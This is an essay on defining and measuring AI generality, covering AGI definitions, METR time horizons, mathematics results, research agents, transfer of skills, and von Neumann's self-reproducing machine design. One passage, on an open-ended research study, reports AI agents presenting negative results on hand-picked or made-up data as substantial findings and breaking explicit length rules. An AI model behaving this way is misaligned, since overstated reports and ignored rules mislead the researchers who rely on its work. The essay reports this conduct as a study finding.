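You can safely assume that a chess grandmaster is good at learning other things too, because nobody is born knowing chess. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that this inference fails for a program, because its developers can give it as much skill as they like, either by building in their own knowledge or by supplying more practice.

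Chollet describes a program that stores a good move for each of an enormous number of situations. In a new situation, it looks up the most similar stored one and copies that move. With unlimited data, such a program could master any video game, but its skill at one game would not help it learn another.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills across some range of tasks. A fair comparison must account for the knowledge each system started with, how much practice it had, and how different the new tasks are from those it or its developers had already encountered.

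OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2, had superhuman skill, at least at first, but was not very intelligent in Chollet's sense. It trained on 45,000 years of play, roughly 13,500 times the 3.3 years of practice that someone gets by playing eight hours a day for ten years. Even then it could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

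A test's final score alone does not show how efficiently a system reached it. Chollet designed ARC, a set of visual puzzles that rely as little as possible on acquired knowledge. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), systems with similar accuracy on these puzzles have differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether intelligence is only efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. This matters for forecasting because a machine that needs a thousand times as much practice as a person may still learn to do the job if practice is easy to get. Developers can simulate millions of games overnight, but they can't do that with heart operations or labour negotiations. Chollet's measure of learning efficiency is therefore most useful for predicting performance on tasks where practice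 is scarce.

### Grids and profiles

Most people who ask whether a machine is general want to know what it can do compared with a person. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) addresses this question with a grid called "Levels of AGI". The rows show how well a system performs, and the columns show whether the system is narrow or general.

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Ordinary software, or people doing the work |
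| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3. Expert | Better than 90 percent of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional | Better than 99 percent |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

To reach a level in the general column, a system must perform at that level on most tasks that don't require a body, including learning new skills. Systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so one that writes English is compared only with people who are fluent in it. Morris and colleagues put the chatbots of September 2023 at level 1 in the general column and the Go program AlphaGo at level 4 in the narrow one. A calculator is at level 0 in the narrow column because it isn't AI. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that passes small jobs to human workers, is also at level 0, but in the general column because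 the workers can do almost anything.

This grid classifies systems only by capability, so one that could do most jobs would qualify even if the law banned it from doing any of them.

Whether a system can do "most" tasks depends on which tasks are counted, and nobody has agreed on a list. If a system matches the median skilled adult on 60 of 100 tasks and someone adds 50 that it fails, it passes only 60 of 150, and its level drops even though the system hasn't changed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use five levels of generality instead of two categories, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* explains that these levels depend on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are. This is an improvement, because a system that can do a hundred related things is neither as narrow as a calculator nor as general as a person,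 but assigning a level still requires a list of tasks.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten domains based on a standard psychological theory of human mental abilities. The domains include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, visual processing, speed, and storing new long-term memories. Each is worth 10 percent, and a score of 100 percent means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 percent.

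The total score can mislead, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. A system with full marks in nine domains and no ability to store memories would score 90 percent despite having a kind of amnesia. They compare a mind to an engine, which is limited by its weakest part. An engine with no fuel pump would not run, even if its other parts were perfect. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) makes a similar objection to the equal weights. Multiplying the ten results instead of adding them would give the system without memory a zero, which seems too harsh for something that could still answer most questions better than a person.

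Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing all ten results along with the total. In the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose no total. They list ten faculties of their own, including attention, social cognition and awareness of one's own thinking. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of adults in a representative sample that the system outperforms. A system that beat the median adult on all ten would have no major weakness that this test can detect.

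### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence. If we listed every kind of task, gave each a weight and calculated that a system had an intelligence of 3.56, someone else could choose equally sensible weights and get a very different answer. They see no fact that could settle which answer was right.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human patterns of ability "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with surprising failures. An image classifier may label thousands of photographs correctly and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the common criticism that such mistakes prove the system understands nothing, since people fall for optical illusions and nobody takes that as proof that humans lack general intelligence. They also argue that a high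 score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine has the other abilities we would expect in a person with that score.

Their view also changes how we should expect AI to progress. They agree with the philosopher Susan Schneider that AI could surpass us in most respects without ever passing through a stage where it is roughly like a person, so anyone waiting for that stage as a warning might wait too long.

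This objection matters because I. J. Good's argument from the 1960s and many later forecasts assume that machines can be ranked by overall intelligence. But it still allows some comparisons. If one system does at least as well as another on every task and better on some, it ranks higher under any set of weights. Even when neither is better at everything, one can handle a much wider range of tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

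Chollet instead proposes choosing a range of tasks openly and measuring within it. He thinks human tasks are the only range we can currently assess meaningfully. This choice favours humans, and another species could reasonably choose different tasks, but it is reasonable if we want to know whether machines can replace humans.

### Are humans general?

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, think that even human intelligence isn't general. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever, although it isn't hard to write a program that plays much better. They conclude that humans are bad at chess, and that Carlsen seems good only because we compare him with other humans.

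*On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes LeCun's example of a limitation in human vision. About a million nerve fibres carry signals from each eye to the brain. LeCun thinks that if a surgeon shuffled these fibres at random, even in infancy, the brain would never learn to see as well, although the signals would contain the same information. The brain's connections are mostly local, so it relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image, a limitation we don't notice because nobody's fibres are shuffled.

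Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. An SAI system could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they can't. The researchers would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis says a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

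Both sides are right about the fraction of *possible* problems a system can solve, but that fraction is not very interesting. Goldfeder and colleagues rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which all problem-solving methods perform equally well on average across every possible problem. As Chollet points out, that average gives equal weight to problems that would never come up in our universe. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent one system from being good at everything people care about.

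SAI is also closer to AGI than it sounds, because a system that could learn to beat people at any human task would be general in the ordinary sense of the word. The main difference is that SAI is defined by how fast a system can learn rather than by what it can do. Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but unlike him, they don't want to use human performance as the main yardstick.

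They also predict that a system built to fold both proteins and laundry will do worse at each than a specialist. This is plausible if the specialist and the generalist have the same resources. But a general system may have many more customers to share the cost of building it and, as they concede, skills learned on one task sometimes help with another.

### Hard cases

The definitions differ most on unusual systems, such as the two machines in the table. One is a bundle of ten thousand narrow programs that never change. The other stores all the knowledge in every library but loses whatever it learns in a conversation when that conversation ends.

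| Definition | Fixed bundle | Learned but forgetful machine |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Low, unless it covers many simple environments | High where one conversation is enough to learn the rules |
| Chollet | Almost none | Depends on how fast it learns within a conversation |
| Morris and colleagues | Narrow, because it learns no new skills | Doubtful, because it keeps no new skills |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High for knowledge, nothing for storing memories | Up to 90 percent |
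| Goldfeder and colleagues | Fails | Fails at anything that takes longer than a conversation |

By 2020, separate programs could translate between hundreds of languages, win most games and write poetry. Yampolskiy argues that if engineers combined all of these programs in one agent, it would on average outperform any individual person across all possible problems, though perhaps not humanity as a whole. People can't merge their skills in this way.

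But that conclusion depends heavily on how we take the average. Suppose each of the ten thousand programs in the imaginary world above is perfect at one environment as complex as chess. Together they would score about 0.0095, a ninth of what the simple learner gets from three trivial games.

The bundle also has a more practical weakness, because something must choose which programs to use for each request, and in what order. Reading a loan contract in Portuguese, checking the interest and writing a polite complaint to the bank would take a translator, a calculator and a letter-writer. Ten thousand programs form almost 50 million pairs, so nobody could write instructions for every combination. A program that could choose and order them for any request would itself have much of the generality that the separate programs lack.

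K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, developed the most detailed version of the bundle, which his *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) calls "comprehensive AI services". Drexler imagines a growing collection of services that together can do whatever people need, rather than one machine that thinks like a person. In a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he explained that "comprehensive" plays the same role as "general" in AGI. He avoided "general" because people tend to assume that an AGI must be an agent with goals of its own. In his view, agents are just one kind of product that the collection can supply.

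Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system along with its built-in tools. Counting such a collection as one intelligence may seem like cheating, but they point out that the human brain also has specialised parts. They admit that, awkwardly, a person with a calculator would then count as more intelligent than the same person without one.

Unlike the fixed bundle, Drexler's collection of services keeps expanding. If engineers have to design each new service, the ability to handle new tasks belongs to the engineers, just as Mechanical Turk's generality belongs to its workers. If the collection can produce a service for an unfamiliar task by itself, it is general by most of these definitions, even if no single part of it is. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler later wrote that his model fitted reality "quite well", although language models had developed very differently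 from what he expected.

A fixed bundle of abilities could still have enormous effects. If it covered nearly every task workers do, it might be a general substitute for them, as the tractor was for horses. It would stop being a general substitute once people moved to new kinds of work it didn't cover.

Some people can name the day of the week for any date in the last three centuries, and so can a short program. Some of these people have significant disabilities and are sometimes called "savants", though Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people object to the label, partly because it stereotypes them. But even someone who needs a lot of help with daily life can usually recognise a friend, find the kitchen and learn a new neighbour's name, none of which the program can do. The person and the program give the same answers, so we can't tell from the answers alone whether a narrow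 or a general system produced them.

The learned but forgetful machine is the closest to real products. It would be like a brilliant employee who starts every day as if it were their first. This hardly matters for answering a tax question, but it matters a great deal for running a department, because much of what a manager knows isn't in any library.

Developers can work around a system's poor long-term memory by giving it notes to read at the start of each conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", and argue that they hide the weakness and will fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. But if we judge systems by what they can do, as Morris and colleagues recommend, the method shouldn't matter, just as it doesn't when people with poor memories keep diaries. We can test whether notes are good enough by giving the system a job that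 lasts several weeks and checking whether it improves. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition used by Hendrycks and colleagues also doesn't specify whether a system counts if it performs well only when someone prompts it.

### What narrow victories can predict

Machines have beaten people at arithmetic, then chess, then Go. This record is good evidence that they will beat people at more tasks with clear rules and easy practice. It supports a forecast of general ability only if we also assume that whatever worked on the earlier tasks will work on the remaining ones, without people having to invent a new solution for each.

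Suppose machines have surpassed people at 100 tasks in 50 years, and 9,900 remain. That record fits two forecasts equally well. If each task needs a new invention and engineers keep up the same pace, the rest will take another 4,950 years. If a single method turns out to work on most of them, the rest could take less than ten.

We often infer from a person's skill at one task that they will be good at others, and we are usually right. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness, where someone who does well in one sport tends to do well in others. A stranger who can run 100 metres in eleven seconds can probably also swim better than average. The same inference fails for a sports car, which covers the distance much faster but can't swim at all.

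A machine can play championship chess without general intelligence. In 1973 the AI pioneer Allen Newell listed the abilities that chess seemed to require, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Many researchers therefore expected that building a chess champion would bring them closer to general intelligence. But Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 with methods that were no use outside similar board games. A mind with general abilities can learn chess, Chollet writes, but there is "no clear path from the specific to the general". Similarly, early tractors could plough but not weed corn.

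AlphaZero's training method, which mastered three games, gives the premise some support, though in 2019 Chollet knew of no use for the system beyond board games. Language models give it much more support, because a single trained model can do many tasks that nobody programmed separately. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite studies which found that many abilities of AI systems improve together as training computation increases. We'd expect this if the abilities have a common cause, but it doesn't show that the same cause will produce the abilities the models still lack.

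In a well-known 1998 image, Hans Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and social interaction among the peaks. Computer performance was a slowly rising flood, which he expected to cover the peaks within another half century. The image assumes that the same progress carries computers from the easier abilities to the harder ones. If engineers instead had to build a separate system for each ability, success at a thousand easy ones would give us no evidence about the hard ones.

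To judge whether a series of AI victories reflects narrow or general ability, we can look at what people had to change between them. If they wrote a new program, the second victory is mainly evidence of the programmers' ability, but if they only retrained the old one, it is evidence that the training method works for more than one task. The best evidence of general ability is a system that succeeds, without changes, at a task its developers never prepared it for. Two such successes at unrelated tasks would support a forecast of general ability better than twenty systems that are each champion at a different game.

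## How general current AI systems are

Deep Blue, AlphaGo and today's language models can all beat people at something, but they differ in how much work it takes to move them to a new task. Deep Blue's chess methods were no help with Go, so engineers had to start again. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* recounts that it played itself millions of times and within days could defeat the earlier versions of AlphaGo that had beaten the best human players. AlphaZero reused the training method for other games but still needed a new network for each. With a language model, people can reuse the trained network itself, for example to translate a contract and then repair a spreadsheet, by typing a new request.

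Calculators, chess programs and early tractors are a poor reference class for current AI. A language model's success at one task is at least some evidence of how well it will do at another, because the same network attempts both, whereas a tractor's success at ploughing was no evidence that it could weed. This evidence is weaker the more uneven a model's abilities are, and tests from late 2026 show that they are very uneven.

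### Breadth in mathematics

The most impressive results are in mathematics. The blog post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. A few years earlier, people mocked the leading models for failing to multiply numbers consistently. The solved problems include the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's Claude models.

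A sceptic might suspect that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A computer search might disprove it by finding one exception, but a proof must cover all of those numbers.

OpenAI's results suggest otherwise. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, and in October 2026 it published papers on 372 of them, from most broad areas of mathematics. OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Only 78 of the results (21 percent) are counterexamples. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. The model made no publishable progress on more than 90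 percent of the problems, which people hadn't solved either.

These results show great breadth within mathematics, but mathematics has clear rules and answers that a computer can often check. Success there may not carry over to work that lacks them.

### How long a task an agent can finish

Scores on different kinds of test can't be compared directly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tries to put many tasks on one scale by measuring how long each takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work first and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly the form

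*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80 percent horizon, which is *h*/4^(1/*b*). If *b* is 1, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours has an 80 percent horizon of only 4 hours.

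The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. GPT-4 had a horizon of a few minutes. GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached 2 hours 17 minutes, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached about 2 hours 42 minutes that November. In April 2026, Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart of these horizons might soon be obsolete. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

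Even below that limit, the numbers are rough. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it may come from only a few attempts. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the error bars widened by 14 percent. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 16 hours could mean anything from 7 to 37 hours.

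The trend is more reliable than the individual values, since the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the reanalysis. METR first estimated the doubling time at seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary from early 2026, puts it at about three and a half months for models released since 2024, or roughly a tenfold increase each year.

But a tenfold increase in time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises with length. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may explain part of the rapid growth in horizons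 after GPT-4. The best models passed 30 minutes long ago, so it can't explain their growth since then.

GPT-5's performance also varies a great deal among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A person who can do one two-hour programming job can usually make some progress on another, so an average person with a two-hour horizon would probably be more consistent than GPT-5.

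Nearly all of METR's tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR's human completion times also come from people new to the project, so an employee who has worked on the same code for years might finish a "two-hour" task in much less time.

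### Strong and weak results in one model

In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that no public model METR had previously tested could do, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. In November, METR (2026) reported that the successor, Mythos 5.2, was a substantial step above another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

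METR has since added more tasks that call for judgment. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers abilities relevant to AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

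A similar gap appears in ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) tried to measure how far AI's performance in real work lags behind its benchmark scores. He used data that OpenAI and Google have published on their staff's use of AI to compare the length of task models complete at work with the length their benchmark scores imply. At 80 percent reliability, the benchmark figure was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. For the best models available in September, the benchmark figure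 was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's, which puts OpenAI's figure at about 12 minutes.

The exact ratios are uncertain, partly because Naam didn't have METR horizons for these models and converted them from scores on Epoch's index. Naam also discusses the objection that employees may ask for things nobody could do. If one request in five is impossible, a system must complete all the others to reach 80 percent, so its measured 80 percent horizon could be very short even if the system was very capable. But OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original ones, so some of the gap is real.

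### Open-ended research

Research is a good place to look for the cause of this gap, because it combines technical work with decisions about what is worth doing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two papers. Researchers had submitted the papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public, so the agent could not look up the answers. The agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, further credit for experiments, a computer and the open web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

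Both papers were clear rejections, with overall marks of 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, and their first ideas closely resembled those of the human researchers. But they tested these ideas on small datasets they had hand-picked or made up, got negative results, and presented them as substantial findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and broke explicit rules about the length of the paper.

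The agents couldn't turn criticism into better research. Kirgis and colleagues told them to get regular reviews from other AI tools, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The tools identified many of the problems that the human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to the text instead of designing a better experiment.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew an AI had written what they were reading, and may have preferred their own approach. They had spent months on questions that the agents had six days to answer, but the agents finished with hours to spare and more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so lack of time doesn't explain the result well. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Labs have since released stronger models, including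 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the study is better evidence about where agents fail than about how good they are now.

AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis but can't write an acceptable conference paper. The hypothesis was a well-defined problem. Mathematicians had known since 1859 what they wanted to prove, and a computer can check each step of a proof. A researcher who asks why a language model behaves in some way, by contrast, must first decide what would count as an answer, and then notice when an experiment isn't going to provide one.

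### Whether skill transfers

Current training may explain this difference. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can quickly check answers, so developers use it heavily for mathematics and code. If skills learned there carry over to other work, models should become better at judgment without special training; otherwise, developers will have to find a way to train judgment directly.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested this on small language models. They trained copies of a model with 4 billion weights on 5,000 prompts each, using the same learning procedure. They trained one copy on competition mathematics, using a program to check its answers. They trained another on open-ended conversation, using a reward model, a separate network trained on human preferences, to score its replies. They then tested both copies on mathematics, programming and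 conversation.

| Extra training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Conversation | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Practising mathematics raised the programming score by 24 points, although the problems included almost no programming. It also helped with conversation, but only about half as much as practising conversation did. More practice did not close the gap. A model from another research group, trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers, did no better at conversation than the copy that had practised mathematics.

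Transfer in the other direction was surprisingly good. The copy trained on conversation never saw a correct answer during that training, but it did almost as well at mathematics as the copy trained on mathematics. The model may have already learned most of the mathematics in pre-training, so that almost any sensible practice brought it out. Most of the gain in mathematics and programming appeared after only 1,000 prompts, which fits this explanation. If so, the experiment is evidence that pre-training produces broad abilities, but weaker evidence that practice at one task teaches another.

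Much larger models may behave differently, and so may agents that work for days. Controlled tests of agents are scarce. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes that most published studies of this kind train on a single domain, usually code or mathematics, and report gains only in that domain.

Some of the best evidence of transfer in the strongest models is anecdotal. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite technique, which replaces a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses to OpenAI's October results, Sauer reports finding this technique in the solutions to two problems "so different, they could not be farther apart". The model had taken an idea from published papers and used it where its inventor had not. This is sophisticated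 transfer, though both problems were in mathematics.

### Two readings of the gaps

People tend to explain the weak results in one of two ways. Some see them as what remains of a general weakness that is disappearing, and expect judgment to improve as arithmetic, programming and mathematics did. Others think current systems lack the specific ability to recognise, without an outside check, whether their work is worth continuing.

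The record of past gaps favours the first reading. Five years ago, according to Leech and colleagues, AI systems struggled with simple primary-school word problems. The mathematician Daniel Litt, when asked for the hardest problem AI could solve, suggested gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, as a good baseline. He was speaking in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, an interview from before the results of autumn 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, describes agents that wrote a web browser and a compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, although the agents' measured time horizons suggested they shouldn't have managed it. Judgment seems to be improving too. On METR's task of designing tests, models were "clearly below the bar" a year ago, while newer ones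 such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above" it.

The similarity of the failures is some evidence for the second reading. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from two companies, and all three did excellent technical work but made poor decisions about what to do with it. If the weakness were only a remnant, we might expect different models to have lost different parts of it. But the two companies train their models in similar ways, so a shared weakness may reflect that training rather than a limit on what neural networks can learn. Yin and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since conversation improved a great deal once training rewarded it. However, nobody can score a research plan in a second, as a reward model can score a reply.

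Growth rates could help to decide between the readings. Suppose benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as horizons on real work, Naam's ratio for OpenAI, and double every four months. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If horizons on real work also double every four months, they are 20 months behind, and the gap is just a delay. If they double once a year, they will take five years to reach today's benchmark level, and the gap will keep widening. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks imply. That favours the second reading, but four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate.

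Repeating the research experiment would be a more direct test. Kirgis and colleagues plan to try more papers and stronger models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. If the marks rise steadily with each model generation, that would support the remnant reading. If the engineering becomes flawless and reviewers still reject the papers for the same reasons, that would be good evidence that the models lack an ability.

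Even if an AI system could write acceptable papers, its judgment might not extend beyond the kinds it was trained on. Developers could hire thousands of scientists to grade research plans and train a model on the grades. The model might then plan experiments well but still be unable to judge when a charity should abandon a failing project. If it could judge both after training on only one, its developers would have much less reason to worry that every new kind of judgment needs its own training.

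## Machines that make copies of themselves

A language model that proves theorems still can't make the chips it runs on. People have argued about this kind of dependence since long before computers. Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* contains the best-known early discussion. Its narrator visits a country whose people destroyed their machines after reading a treatise on the danger of letting them develop further, and he translates parts of the treatise.

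The fictional treatise considers the objection that machines can never become anything like living things because they have no reproductive system. It concedes that steam engines will never mate and have young, but it compares machines to red clover, which can't make seeds unless a bumblebee visits its flowers. Nobody concludes from this that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, and people could be part of the machines' system in the same way.

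A machine-made thimble raises another difficulty, because no thimble made it and it will never make one. The treatise answers that butterflies don't produce butterflies directly either, since their eggs hatch into caterpillars. It also compares a steam engine to a city, with separate machines "breeding" each of the engine's parts.

The treatise admits that a machine, though superhuman in its own sphere, "shows badly in a dilemma" and may go from bad to worse when something disturbs its normal action. The treatise attributes this weakness to the machines' youth, and adds that an oyster is also prepared only for the emergencies that oysters usually meet.

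Butler may not have believed any of this. In the preface to the second edition, he denied that he was laughing at Darwin and called the argument an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", aimed at a book he declined to name. The clover analogy therefore needs closer examination.

### Does the clover answer work?

A bee's only job for clover is to carry pollen. The clover builds its own roots, leaves and seeds, and every seed contains the instructions for the next plant. A gardener with a paintbrush could do the bee's job without knowing any botany. People do far more to make a steam engine, since they design it, mine the iron, run the machine tools and assemble the parts.

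Clover, unlike engines, can also pass on changes. If a mutation changes the colour of a clover plant's flowers, its offspring may inherit the new colour. But a dent in one engine won't appear in the next engine from the same works, because the works builds engines from drawings kept in an office. To change later engines, someone has to change the drawings.

The whole arrangement of drawings, workshops, machine tools and people is therefore what reproduces, and the engine is one of its products. Butler's fictional author is right that needing help doesn't rule out reproduction, since many living things need it. But the clover is a poor analogy for an engine, because an engine contributes almost nothing to making the next one.

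The analogy works better for predicting how many machines there will be. Bees visit clover because they get nectar, and manufacturers build engines because they get money. The number of clover plants or engines can grow for as long as the bees or manufacturers benefit. America came to have millions of mules in the same way, because the people who bred them benefited.

### Von Neumann's design

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need to build a copy of itself. Animals have offspring as complicated as themselves, but a machine tool is more complicated than the screws it makes. Experience with such machines suggested that a machine couldn't copy itself, because each generation would be simpler than the last.

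Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, explain von Neumann's solution, which has four parts:

- a constructor (A), which can build any machine from a stock of ready-made parts if it has a description of that machine
- a copier (B), which duplicates descriptions
- a controller (C), which switches the other two on in the right order
- a description of A, B and C, written f(A + B + C).

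The controller first starts the copier, which copies the description. It then starts the constructor, which reads the original description and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. Finally, the machine attaches the copied description to the new parts, completing a new machine that can also copy itself.

The machine has to follow the description to build its offspring and also give the offspring a copy. Without the copy, the offspring would work but have no instructions for making another machine. If the machine only copied the description, it would produce more instructions but no offspring.

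The description has to cover only A, B and C. If it also had to describe itself, it would need to contain a description of that description, and so on without end. Von Neumann's copier avoids this by duplicating the marks without interpreting them, as a photocopier duplicates a page of text.

Cells turned out to work in a similar way. Some of their molecular machinery reads DNA to build proteins, and other machinery copies the DNA letter by letter without acting on what it encodes. Freitas and Merkle caution that the match isn't exact, because cells are more complicated.

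The design also allows for extra products. If someone adds a machine D to the description, the next generation is

(A + B + C + D) + f(A + B + C + D),

so every descendant includes a D and the instructions for making more. Suppose D is a thimble press. The reproducing machine can then turn out thimbles for ever, and it doesn't matter that thimbles are sterile. This is a better answer to the thimble objection than the butterfly is.

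All later generations inherit a lasting change to the description, and von Neumann cared more about this than about copying. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explains that he considered self-replication alone trivial, since crystals replicate without becoming more complex. He wanted to know what matter needs before it can evolve. Clover meets that requirement because it carries its own description, which a steam engine lacks.

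A machine doesn't need to be intelligent to copy itself. It doesn't even need to be able to build everything. Freitas and Merkle quote the researcher McMullin, who calls that ability "absurdly overkill" for a machine that only has to copy itself.

The biggest gap in the design is that von Neumann assumed an almost unlimited supply of ready-made parts. He admitted that this set aside half of the problem, perhaps the more important half.

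### The last five percent

Closure is the share of a self-reproducing system's parts and inputs that the system makes for itself. A bacterium in a sugar solution builds nearly everything in its body from simple chemicals. Von Neumann's machine assembles a copy of itself but makes none of the components, so its closure is zero.

High closure is not nearly as good as complete closure, because the supply of outside parts can still limit growth. For example, a factory with 1,000 parts might be able to build another factory every month if it has all of them, but make only 95 percent of them itself. Each new factory then needs 50 parts from outside. If outside suppliers deliver 500 parts a month in total and nobody stores the surplus, the factories can add only ten a month, however many there are.

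In general, if suppliers deliver *S* parts a month, a factory has *P* parts and closure is *c*, the largest number of new factories a month is

*S* / (*P* × (1 − *c*)).

| Months | Factories at 95% closure | At 99% closure | At 100% closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 8 | 56 | 164 | 256 |
| 12 | 96 | 364 | 4,096 |

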